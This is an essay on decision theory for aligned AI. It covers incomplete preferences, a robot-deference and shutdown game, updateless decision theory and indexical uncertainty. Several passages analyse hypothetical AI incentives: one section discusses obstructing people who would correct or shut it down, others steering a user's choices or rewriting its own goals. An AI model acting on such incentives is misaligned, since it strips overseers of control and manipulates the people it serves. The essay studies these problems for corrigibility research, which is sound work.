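If several utility functions fit the facts, the AI can keep all of them. It then prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first option at least as much expected utility as the second, and at least one gives it more. If some functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher, the AI has no preference between them.

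In the running example, we can drop the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and treat Ana's two possible wishes as two functions. As before, the garden scores 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, the workshop scores 0 and 1, and asking scores 0.9 under both.

No plan is better than another in both cases. Asking is much better than building the garden if she wants the workshop, but slightly worse if she wants the garden.

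Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose adding a water tap makes the garden 0.1 better under both functions, so that its scores become 1.1 and 0.1. If the AI had been indifferent between the plain garden and the workshop, it would now prefer the garden. But the workshop still scores higher under the second function, so the AI still has no preference.

The advantage over averaging is that the AI needs neither weights nor a common scale, because doubling every score under one function cannot change which plans beat which. The disadvantage is that the AI often has no guidance. The average favoured asking, but without it the AI needs a further rule of choice:

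| Rule | Plans that remain | Needs weights? | Needs a common scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest average | Ask | Yes | Yes |
| Keep every plan that no other plan beats | All three | No | No |
| Keep every plan that is best under at least one function | Garden, workshop | No | No |
| Take the plan with the best worst score | Ask | No | Yes |

The rule of keeping only plans that are best under at least one function excludes asking, the most sensible plan, because asking comes second under both. One remedy is to add every weighted mixture of the two functions to the set. Asking is then best under any mixture that gives each function a weight of at least 0.1, so the rule keeps it, but also keeps the other two plans.

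The worst-score rule also depends on where each function's zero is set, which makes no difference when ranking options by their average score. If 1 is subtracted from every score under the second function, the worst scores become −1 for the garden, 0 for the workshop and −0.1 for asking, so the AI builds the workshop.

Eckersley lists other things an AI could do when it has no preference, such as doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option and doing research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal. Instructing the AI to ask Ana whenever the functions disagree would give the right result for her, but that instruction comes from outside the set of functions. It also assumes she has an answer to give. If nothing about her favours either building, her answer cannot reveal a wish she already had, though giving it might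 lead her to form one.

If Ana does have a wish, dropping the credences wastes information. A set of functions suits only what the facts leave open, so an AI could combine the two methods. It would give a probability to each possible state of the facts and, for each state, keep the set of functions that those facts allow. It could still write down all its utility functions in advance and calculate expected utility under each. The objection that an aligned AI does not maximise expected utility then succeeds only in part, because the AI lacks a single function that ranks all its options.

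### A robot that can defer

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, which she alone knows. She first sends the robot a record of her choices between acts, which the robot uses to estimate her utility function. The robot then compares a new act with the status quo. It can carry out the act at once, do nothing, or defer by proposing the act and letting her allow it or switch the robot off.

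Their first result says when the robot should defer:

| | The robot knows her utility function | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

Suppose the new act is either 1 better or 1 worse than the status quo, and the human judges correctly nine times out of ten. A robot that is certain the act is better gets 1 by acting and only 0.9 by deferring, so it acts. A robot that is 60% confident gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by acting and 0 by keeping the status quo. If it defers, it gets 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept supervision even from someone who makes mistakes.

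Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

The argument for incomplete preferences concerns a person who has two utility functions but still has to choose. Suppose Ana cares about beauty and usefulness, and is choosing between a garden, which scores 1 for beauty and 0 for usefulness, and a workshop, which scores the reverse. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone in her position makes each choice using a weighted average of the two scores, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. If her weight on beauty averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it exceeds 0.5 about 84% of the time. She picks the garden on those occasions and the workshop on the rest.

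A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to the human, even though she is perfectly rational by the model's standards. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a rational human can report that two acts are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, whether or not the robot is uncertain. They call current methods for aligning language models "flawed from the start" because people who rate pairs of answers usually have to pick one.

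This is a strong argument for letting people say that they cannot choose, but it does not show that an AI with a single utility function must fail them. "Never worse" includes cases in which the robot cannot rank its own options either, and then the model does not determine what it should do. Under the first result, an uncertain robot may also defer to someone it mistakes for error-prone. Ana never reverses a choice when one option is better on both counts, a pattern that random errors need not follow. A robot with a richer model of people could look for this pattern even in forced choices.

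To handle shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues depart from ordinary utility functions in a different way. They want a robot that obeys a command to shut down, does not cause its own shutdown, and otherwise does its tasks well. No finite bonus for obeying is large enough for every number of tasks. If the bonus is 10 and the robot can gain 3 per task by ignoring a shutdown command, it will obey with three tasks left and disobey with four. An infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks disappear.

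Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking, which compares options by obedience first and uses the value of the tasks only to break ties. This can rank every pair of options, so no preference is left undefined, but it violates the condition that a large enough gain of one kind can always outweigh a loss of another. They admit that such priorities are hard to apply more widely. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty.

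*Beyond Preferences* builds on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to describe a use of incomplete preferences that is closer to the shutdown problem. If an assistant adds up its scores across all the instructions it receives, it has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easy ones. The proposed remedy is to have it rank outcomes completely when the sequence of instructions is the same and have no preference between outcomes when the sequences differ. It would then do each task well without trying to influence which instructions come next. It remains unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

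Benavoli and colleagues assume Bayesian reasoning and take maximising human utility as the robot's goal, though they do not fully endorse utilitarianism. Their results also depend on the human and the robot both knowing the probabilities with which the game begins, the robot always being able to find the best act to propose, and the human reporting her choices honestly. They prove that she has no reason to lie in the basic game, but leave repeated games and games with several people and robots for later work. They also accept a criticism by Garber and colleagues that their guarantees can fail when the human and the robot hold different beliefs about the world.

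### Exploitation by a series of trades

A standard argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them can trade its way to a loss. Suppose the AI has a plan for a garden with a tap, which scores 1.1 and 0.1 under the two functions. A trader offers to swap it for the workshop, which scores 0 and 1. The AI has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap the workshop for the plain garden, which scores 1 and 0. The AI again has no preference and may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with a garden without a tap, which scores lower under both functions than the garden it started with.

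*Beyond Preferences* reports that Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of this argument, and that Thornley replies that whether the agent loses out depends on which choices it may make during the sequence. An agent can refuse any offer that is worse than something it has already turned down. After giving up the garden with the tap, the AI would refuse the plain garden and keep the workshop. The philosopher Sami Petersen has developed this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such losses.

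A drawback of the rule is that it makes the AI's choice depend on its past. An AI that had never owned the garden with the tap could still swap the workshop for the plain garden. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options that remain, and *Beyond Preferences* takes the success of Thornley's and Petersen's replies as a reason to doubt this assumption. It seems reasonable for an agent to avoid undoing its earlier choices, but doing so partly fills the gap in the AI's preferences. After the first swap, the AI treats the workshop as better than the plain garden, although nothing about Ana supports this.

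The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the wider argument that AI systems will come to maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. In a summary of Bales's paper, Harris divides the argument into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how an expected utility maximiser will behave. Bales argues that all three are false. According to *Beyond Preferences*, he also holds that acting as a maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. A logically omniscient agent would not face any drawbacks that come from computation. For such an agent, the most important reply is that it can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

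### The cost of hedging for ever

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, raised a practical worry in reply to Armstrong. If the vagueness in an AI's goals never goes away, the AI may forever spend resources on values that people might have had but do not, and over a whole civilisation's future the waste could be astronomical.

Armstrong accepts that some vagueness would always remain, but considers the loss tolerable if the alternative is an AI that confidently maximises the wrong function. He adds that the loss is smaller if human values have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. Suppose an AI divides its resources equally between two candidate values, only one of which people hold. Half the value is lost if value is proportional to resources, but only about 29% if it grows with their square root. Diminishing returns help less when there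 are many candidates. With ten, the losses are 90% and about 68%.

Dai also argues that such an AI might prevent people from resolving their doubts about what they value. If they settled on something more definite, their values would no longer match the AI's, and they would want to change it or shut it down. The AI would have a reason to obstruct them unless its designers had already found a way to make it accept correction. But Dai suggests that such a method would already provide most of what is needed to make the AI safe. Armstrong replied that his method was one of several he was working on, and that people might use it once other attempts to work out human values had gone as far as they could.

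The worry about waste assumes that people have definite values which the AI's vague goal fails to capture. If the goal would remain vague even with complete knowledge, serving both candidate values wastes nothing, because neither is wrong. But people who have no settled values today may still be able to reach some by thinking longer, and an AI that served both candidates in the meantime could use up the resources before they had finished.

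## Not knowing where or who one is

Suppose the AI knows everything about its world except its own place in it. The world contains two identical copies of the AI, one in Ana's house and one in Ben's. Ana wants a garden and Ben wants a workshop. Each copy aims to satisfy the resident of its house, and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rooms look the same, so neither copy can tell whose house it is in.

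Each copy can build either thing, which makes four complete worlds:

| World | Score for the copy in Ana's house | Score for the copy in Ben's house |
|---|---|---|
| Both build gardens | 1 | 0 |
| Both build workshops | 0 | 1 |
| Ana gets a garden, Ben a workshop | 1 | 1 |
| Ana gets a workshop, Ben a garden | 0 | 0 |

The first two worlds each get two different scores. A function has only one output for each input, so "satisfy the resident of this house" is not a function of worlds. The derivation of U* assumed that the preference-fixing facts have exactly one value in every world, but what "the resident of this house" wants has two values in each of these two worlds.

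A copy that looked at the number on its door would learn where it is, but it would not rule out any worlds, because it already knew that one of the two copies would see that number.

### Worlds with a marked inhabitant

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more, although he already knew every proposition true in his world. Lewis concludes that the god would learn that he has a certain property, such as living on the tallest mountain.

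Desires can have the same form. A god who wants exactly this world to be actual may or may not also want to be the one with the manna. If he does, he has an additional desire, but it is not a desire for any further proposition to be true.

For Lewis, a proposition is a set of worlds, and "I am in Ana's house" matches no such set. Demski's proposal to value propositions instead of worlds therefore helps in this case only if the AI's propositions include sentences with "I" and "here".

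Someone might object that the gods are ignorant about which world they are in, because there could be a second world just like theirs in which they have traded places. Lewis grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a god who knew he was not in the second world could still not know which of the two mountains in his own world he was on. Similarly, numbering the copies of the AI doesn't tell a copy which one it is. It may know that copy 1 is in Ana's house and copy 2 is in Ben's without knowing whether it is copy 1.

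The standard repair is to define utility on centred worlds, each of which is a world with a marked individual, place and time in it. Lewis credits the idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. A single world may contain one cat safe on a roof and a similar cat in a dog's jaws. The cat wants that world with the cat on the roof marked, and fears the same world with the cat in the dog's jaws marked.

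Lewis uses an insomniac to show that the marked time matters too. The man knows that he lies awake throughout the night of 13–14 February 1978. At 3:49 he still wonders what time it is, and he could not work it out from any further fact about that night.

If c is the marked position, the expected utility of an act becomes

EU(a) = Σ P(w, c | a) × U(w, c)

where the sum runs over all centred worlds. Each row in the table above now gives two centred worlds, and each has one score. If a copy gives equal credence to the two houses, building a garden is worth 0.5, building a workshop is worth 0.5, and asking the resident first is worth 0.9 if the delay costs 0.1, as before.

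Lewis says that this change leaves the rest of decision theory almost as it was. His example, borrowed from the philosopher John Perry, is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor of the main library at Stanford and has to go down to get out. The other is on a low floor of the Widener library and has to go up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man in each, which makes eight possibilities. If he gives a probability of 0.7 to being at Stanford, he should go down.

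Lingens can also find out where he is by combining what he reads with what he sees. If books convince him that exactly one person in the world has the view he has now, and that this person is at Stanford, he can conclude that he is at Stanford. Two copies of an AI with the same camera view cannot use this method.

Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, raises an objection to Lewis's account of belief that concerns worlds in which the believer does not exist. On Lewis's account, a belief is true of a world if the believer has the right property there. But Turner's belief that there is no world peace ought to be true of some worlds that do not contain Turner, and he has no properties in those worlds. Similarly, a utility function over worlds with the AI marked in them assigns no number to a world without the AI. This hardly affects the AI's choices, because the AI exists at some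 time in every world it can bring about, including those in which someone later switches it off. But nobody could use the function to judge whether building the AI was a good idea.

### Dai's argument against independence

Lingens can ignore the other amnesiac, because going down gets him out if he is at Stanford, whatever the man at Widener does. Dai (2009) argues in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that expected utility theory may not apply when what happens at one location matters at the other.

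The independence axiom is one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p above zero, an agent that satisfies it prefers A to B if and only if it prefers

pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C

The first gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and the second gives B in place of A. The usual defence of the axiom is that if C happens, neither A nor B does, so C should make no difference to which of them is better. This is why an agent can work out the utility of an act in each possible world separately and then take the average.

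The defence fails if p is the probability of being at one of two locations in the same world, because both locations exist. Events at one may physically affect the other, which makes it unclear what counts as the consequences of a choice at one location. The agent's preferences may also link the two, in which case those consequences have no utility independent of what happens at the other location.

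Dai gives an example of linked preferences. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C.

Averaging over locations does not easily give this answer. "I get vaccine A" has no definite utility, because it is better than "I get vaccine B" only if the other person gets B. "We both get vaccine A" has a definite utility, but that utility is the same at both locations, so the probability of being the original does not affect the average.

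Putting first A and then B in place of C in the axiom makes the conflict explicit. The axiom requires that you prefer

pA + (1 − p)A to pB + (1 − p)A

if and only if you prefer

pA + (1 − p)B to pB + (1 − p)B

because both preferences come down to whether A is better than B. Let the first term of each sum stand for what the original gets and the second for what the copy gets. Then the first preference is for matching vaccines over different ones, which you don't have. The second is for different vaccines over matching ones, which you do have.

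An AI can face the same problem without a button like C. Suppose a village wants exactly one workshop, and two identical copies of the AI live at opposite ends of it and cannot communicate. If both always build, the village has two workshops, and if neither does, it has none. The copies do better if each builds with probability p, using its own source of randomness. The probability that only the northern copy builds is p(1 − p), and the same goes for the southern copy, so they succeed with probability

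2p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.5, and even then it is only 0.5. A shared coin would be useless, since both copies would do the same thing. If each copy could see which end of the village it was at, the plan "build if you are in the north" would always succeed.

The utility of building "here" depends on whether the other copy builds. If the other copy builds with probability q, building here succeeds with probability 1 − q and not building succeeds with probability q. Building here therefore has no definite utility until something settles q.

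### Counting location as part of the state

A commenter on Dai's essay replies that an agent at a different location is in a different state of the world, so one can compute a utility for each state as usual. The commenter adds that a description of the world is incomplete unless it specifies which thing in it is the agent. Another commenter calls this "a refusal to answer", because someone could give a digital mind perfect amnesia, and it would then not know which thing in the world it was.

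That objection is inconclusive if the agent can spread its credence over several complete states, as it does with centred worlds. But in the village, adding the agent's location to the state is not enough. Suppose each copy treats the other's behaviour as independent of its own and starts with a probability q = 0.3 that the other will build. Each then expects building to succeed with probability 0.7, so both build and the village gets two workshops.

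If the copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, always building and never building each have an expected utility of 0, and tossing a coin has an expected utility of 0.5. The copy can then choose the coin toss by maximizing ordinary expected utility, provided that the toss is one of its options.

Tossing a coin between two worthless acts is worth something here because, when each copy tosses its own coin, exactly one of them builds half the time. Neither fixed plan can produce that outcome, so the coin toss is not a gamble between "both build" and "neither builds". A commenter on Dai's essay compares this to a mother who has one car to give away. She does not mind whether her son or her daughter gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, so her preference need not violate independence.

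About fifteen years later, Dai accepted much of this. If pressing C is strong evidence that the other person also presses C, then it leads to one person getting each vaccine. That outcome is not a mixture of "we both get A" and "we both get B", so preferring C does not violate independence. Dai explained that the essay had assumed causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its act causes, not what the act indicates about others. Under that theory, pressing C amounts to an even chance of getting A or B yourself, and strictly preferring it does violate independence. Dai therefore came to think the vaccine example was more of an argument against causal decision theory, but that the argument from physical interaction might still work.

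Another example from the discussion suggests that a similar repair is available there. You enter a room with two buttons, press one, lose your memory of it and enter the room again. Button X pays 100 dollars with probability p each time. Button Y pays 150 dollars with the same probability, but only if it has not paid already. Since you cannot tell the visits apart, you press the same button both times, unless you have a source of randomness. The total expected payments are:

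- for X, 2p × 100;
- for Y, (2p − p²) × 150.

With p = 0.5, X pays 100 dollars on average and Y pays 112.50. With p = 0.9, X pays 180 and Y pays only 148.50. Yet the independence axiom seems to imply that Y is better for every p, because 150 dollars is better than 100.

The commenter explains that pressing Y pays 150 dollars with a probability lower than p, because there is an even chance that this is the second visit, in which case the prize has already gone with probability p. The prize is therefore still there with probability 1 − p/2, and one press pays with probability p(1 − p/2). When the agent uses this probability, it can average over the two visits as usual, and the axiom holds.

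The drawback of this repair is that the agent cannot settle its beliefs before choosing, because the probability that the prize is still there depends on which button it has decided to press. It has to work out what it should believe under each plan. Dai went further in 2009 and concluded that the "probability of being at a location" needs a new meaning in terms of the decisions it supports. Until it has one, in Dai's view, it is unclear what people disagree about when they argue over such probabilities.

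### Choosing for every copy at once

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Dai's essay, thinks the problem goes beyond location. He considers independence an approximation for any kind of uncertainty, since agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. Suppose a fair coin decides whether agent A or agent B comes to exist, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 2 units of what the other values. Calculated before the toss, the expected amount of what each agent values is 0.5 units if each would serve itself and 1 unit if each would serve the other. Nesov requires that each agent can tell whether the other would have kept to the deal.

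A commenter objects that A cannot do anything for B in a world where B does not exist. Nesov answers that people care about worlds they are absent from, such as the world after their own death. This seems right, but the two cases still differ. Both houses and both copies are real, so an AI that cares only about the actual world has to take the other copy into account. Trading with someone who does not exist requires a further commitment to what would have happened, and the puzzle called counterfactual mugging depends on the same commitment.

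Nesov and Dai both propose that an agent choose a whole strategy instead of a single act. For Nesov, not knowing one's location then constrains the choice, because a strategy must prescribe the same act in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) develops the proposal into what became known as updateless decision theory. In this theory, the agent is a program S that takes an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. A world is also a program, and it may run S in several places. If S returns Y for the input X, it does so everywhere the world runs S on X.

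The AI therefore doesn't have to determine which copy it is. In the vaccine example, the world runs S twice with the same input, and the output "press C" gives each vaccine to one person. In the two-house example, the inputs differ once the copies have seen the door numbers. S can then return "garden" for Ana's number and "workshop" for Ben's, which satisfies both residents.

If the AI is unsure which world-program is the real one, its utility function takes in the complete histories of all the candidates together. With two candidates, whose histories are E₁ and E₂, the function might be

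U(E₁, E₂) = 0.6 × u₁(E₁) + 0.4 × u₂(E₂)

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 then work just like probabilities, and the AI is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Dai explains that preferences split up in this way if what the agent wants to happen in one program does not depend on what happens in the other. They would not split up this way if U were the product of u₁ and u₂. Dai keeps the general form, which allows preferences with or without this independence.

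Updateless decision theory handles copies of an agent by leaving words like "this" and "here" out of the agent's goals. A utility function over whole histories cannot express the goal "satisfy the resident of this house", so designers must replace it with something like "satisfy the resident of every house that contains a copy". Dai later wrote that removing such words had seemed "great for a while", but that people plausibly have values that depend on them, and that translating those values may not be straightforward.

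Ana's and Ben's wishes also need weights under the new goal. With centred worlds, the weights are the AI's credences about where it is, so a copy that is 90% sure it is in Ana's house will mostly do what Ana wants. With whole histories, the weights set how much each resident's satisfaction counts, and somebody has to choose them. Ana's possible wishes already needed a common scale, and now the wishes of two people need one too.

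### An egoist before and after copying

Goals that refer to "me" can also put an agent in conflict with its own successors. One example, from the discussion under Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, is an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the 2 units away. Both copies will be its successors, and 2 units are better than 1. But the chooser will also be an egoist. By then "me" refers to the chooser alone, so it takes 1 unit for itself. The original egoist can foresee this, and so has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before the copying. (The egoist here values only its own perceptions, which is one of three designs for a selfish agent that Dai considers.)

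An AI with the goal "satisfy the resident of this house" has the same problem if someone is about to copy it into Ana's house and Ben's. Suppose one copy will receive a load of timber, which would be worth 1 to that copy's resident or 2 to the other resident. Before the copying, each house is equally likely to be "this house", so the AI prefers that the copy pass the timber on, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for keeping it. Once the copy with the timber knows which house it is in, it keeps the timber for its own resident.

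At each moment, the AI still has a utility function over centred worlds. But the function ranks outcomes differently once the centre has moved, so an AI that foresees the change has a reason to rewrite its goal. If the goal had been to satisfy Ana and Ben equally, the AI would have favoured passing on the timber both before and after the copying.

### The people who built this system

An AI that serves particular people needs a goal that identifies them. Designers could specify these people by their relation to the AI, as in "the people who built this system", or by a detailed description.

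Nesov defends the use of relations with a comparison to computer files. A number in a computer's memory may record where a piece of data begins in its files. The number still leads to that data if someone moves the whole computer, but not if someone copies the number alone to a computer with different files. It contains almost no information about the data and works only because the two stay together. In the same way, a person can care about themselves without having a full description of themselves. This is Nesov's answer to a puzzle in *Where do selfish values come from?*, where Dai points out that nobody is born with such a description in their brain.

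Lewis's example of the madman Heimson, who believes he is the philosopher David Hume, shows that the same pointer can refer to different things depending on who has it. Everything in Heimson's head that is relevant to the belief may match what was in Hume's, but Hume was right and Heimson is wrong, because each applies the property of being Hume to himself. Similarly, two copies of an AI in different houses may store the same goal, "satisfy the resident of this house", but Ana's happiness fulfils it for the copy in her house and Ben's for the copy in his.

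According to Lewis, people can have beliefs about a particular individual through acquaintance, which requires that their own states depend extensively on that individual in a way suited to carrying reliable information. People are acquainted in this sense with authors they have read and the driver of the car in front, but not with a stranger who has passed on his germs and caused traffic jams, however much he has changed their lives. An AI is probably acquainted with its builders, since its program reflects many of their decisions. The workers who made its chips also affected it, but little in the AI would reveal anything about them.

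Lewis is less hopeful about descriptions, because one that picked out Hume in every possible world would have to capture his essence, and Lewis doubts that even Hume knew what that was. In practice, though, a specification like Hibbard's, with an address and photographs, is usually enough to find someone.

Copies and look-alikes affect the two methods differently:

| Situation | "The woman in this house" | A detailed description of Ana |
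|---|---|---|
| A look-alike of Ana lives elsewhere | Refers to Ana | May fit both women |
| Someone moves the AI to another woman's house | Refers to the other woman | Refers to Ana |
| Someone copies the AI into another woman's house | Refers to a different woman for each copy | Refers to Ana for both copies |
| The AI, Ana and the house all have exact doubles | Refers to one woman for each copy, but neither copy can tell which | Fits both women |

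In the last case, the uncertainty often does no harm. The two copies receive the same evidence and do the same thing, so if both women want gardens, both get one. The uncertainty matters when an act has effects beyond the house. If only one of the women has a bank account in the nearby town, a copy that pays money into that account cannot tell whether it is helping the woman it is meant to serve.

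Using a relation also requires the AI to locate itself. Lewis (1983), in *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, points out that we can identify other people by their relation to a subject only after we have identified the subject, which we cannot do in the same way. His solution is again to treat the possibilities as individuals situated in worlds. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* argues that AIXI cannot find itself in any of its models of the universe, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Nesov doubts that AIXI's programs have to be read as models of a world that contains it. If the commenter is right, unlimited reasoning can make it harder for an agent to use a pointer to itself.

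Designers can avoid some of these problems by having the AI's goal refer to its program instead of the particular machine. Dai notes that in updateless decision theory, "the program that is you" means a string of source code, which does not depend on who or where you are. "The people who wrote the program with this source code" therefore refers to the same people for every copy, wherever it runs, and the AI does not need photographs to identify them. The phrase is ambiguous only if two teams independently wrote the same program, as would happen if a distant planet contained an exact double of the laboratory and everyone in it. The AI would then have to serve both teams unless its goal also specified the team "here".

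## Whether observation should change what an agent values

If an AI's goal is to serve whoever wrote its program, its beliefs about the world change as it observes more and learns who that is, but its utility function stays the same. Designers could also build an AI whose utility function changes with what it observes.

Suppose two AIs land on an island, find a village in the north, and conclude that nobody else lives there. One values the wellbeing of everyone on the island, whoever they turn out to be. The other comes to value only the people it meets on arrival. Both serve the northern village in the same way until they discover another village in the south. The first AI then corrects its false belief and serves both villages, while the second learns the same fact but has no reason to help the southerners.

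An agent that gives a possibility zero probability behaves at first like one that stops caring what happens in it, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. In both cases, the possibility no longer affects the agent's choices.

An agent with changing values may also have a motive to manipulate what it learns. Suppose Ana's answer will decide whether an AI values gardens or workshops, and the AI judges its actions by the utility it expects under whichever function it ends up with. If it expects 10 units from gardens and 4 from workshops, it has a reason to talk her into gardens. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) proposes an "indifferent" agent, which here would receive 6 extra units if she chose workshops. It then expects 10 units either way, so it gains nothing by steering her, but unfortunately it also gains nothing by asking her.

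### When updating and planning ahead agree

A policy is a complete plan that says what the agent does after each possible observation. An agent can pick the policy that looks best by its prior and follow it, or it can wait, update its beliefs on what it sees, and then pick the best act. In most problems the two methods give the same result. Let w stand for a state that leaves open what the agent does, and let π be a policy. By the prior, the policy is worth

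EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

Usually, what happens in w depends only on what the policy prescribes for the observation o that the agent makes in w. The sum then splits into one part for each observation:

EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) × [ Σ_w P(w | o) × U(w, π(o)) ]

Each bracket contains a single instruction, π(o), so the best policy takes the best act after each observation. An agent that updates will choose the same acts.

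The split fails when the result in one state depends on what the agent would do in another. Nesov describes such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

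The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars under the prior. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs 100 dollars and returns nothing, so an agent that updates keeps its money. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best under its prior and does not re-evaluate it, so it pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, an essay on Dai's updateless decision theory, explains that it pays because its choice affects both outcomes of the coin, and both keep equal weight even after the agent learns which one it is in.

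### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai used this puzzle in 2011 to compare ways of building an agent that cares about itself. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs:

| Design | What its utility depends on | What an observation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | The agent's own perceptions | Its beliefs |
| Fixed | What happens to an individual whose detailed description its designers built in | Only which part of its policy applies |
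| Narrowing | What happens to everyone who has made the same observations as the agent | Its values |

AIXI is perception-based. Dai explains why it would refuse to pay by simplifying it to an agent that considers only two environments, heads and tails, each with probability 0.5. When the agent hears "tails", it assigns probability 1 to the tails environment, where refusing is best. Nesov doubts that this settles what the real AIXI would do. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce observations, so it would have to learn the rules of the game through observations too. A program that conveyed those rules properly might also predict a reward for paying.

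The narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone. With each observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. When it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads. Only that version could get the 10,000 dollars, so the agent refuses to pay.

Dai calls both designs reflectively inconsistent, meaning that such an agent would want to become a different kind of agent. Before the toss, each would rather be an agent that pays, and would spend any amount below 4,950 dollars to become one. The egoist about to be copied had the same kind of reason to rewrite its goal.

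The fixed agent has no such reason. Its description covers the individual under both heads and tails, so it wants the same policy before and after the toss. Dai thinks that people cannot have started out as fixed agents, because they are not born with such a description. They may still be agents of one of the other two kinds, or they may have changed themselves into fixed ones. AI designers, however, can write a description into the program before they switch it on.

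### Freezing values or rewinding them

An unstable agent that can modify itself could freeze its current values. According to Dai, a narrowing AI would do this because it judges the change by its present values, which are best served by staying fixed. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and go back to earlier ones. A narrowing agent that restored the values it had before its first observation would care about everyone, so it would no longer be selfish.

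An AI's choices can depend on when it freezes its values. If it freezes them before Omega tosses the coin, it will pay on tails. If it freezes them afterwards, it will refuse to pay on that toss but will pay if any later toss lands tails. On the island, an AI that froze its values after meeting the northerners would permanently exclude the southerners merely because it landed in the north. Rewinding avoids this arbitrariness, but it may remove the special concern for particular people that the designers wanted.

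Dai mentions a third option, keeping the unstable way of deciding because one values having a decision theory that is not too alien. Dai does not conclude which option is right, and in 2023 still listed the question as an open problem. Updateless decision theory avoids the instability only by leaving words like "me" and "here" out of an agent's goals. Keeping ordinary causal decision theory would not help either, because anyone who could modify themselves would have a reason to abandon it.

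Kosoy is more optimistic. She compares caring more about oneself than about one's copies to the impatience that makes people revise their plans as a reward comes closer. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree about what to value, and she thinks rational versions would negotiate and become a single coherent agent. This is plausible for copies that can all expect to gain from a settlement. It is less clear what settlement an AI should reach between people it has found and people who would have existed if a coin had landed differently.

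### Two possible populations

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two populations exists, and an AI will serve whichever one it finds. A reliable predictor offers to give the heads population 10 units of utility if the coin lands heads, provided that the AI would have given up 1 unit of the tails population's utility if the coin had landed tails. The units are on a common scale and measure changes from what each population would have without the offer.

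| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 1 unit on tails | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI sees that the coin landed tails. An updateless AI can state its preferences using the known function U*, which scores each world by what the people in that world want. It gives up the unit because the policy of doing so has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. But only the tails population exists, so the AI has made actual people worse off for the sake of people who turned out not to exist.

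An AI that comes to value only the people it finds will refuse to pay, since paying now loses 1 unit and gains nothing. Before the toss, it would have wanted to bind itself to pay, and would have given up any amount below 4.5 units to do so. An AI that keeps U* but updates its beliefs also refuses, and it too would have wanted to bind itself beforehand. The conflict between the earlier wish and the later choice can therefore arise without a change in values. It arises whenever the AI stops giving weight to heads, whether through its probabilities or its utilities.

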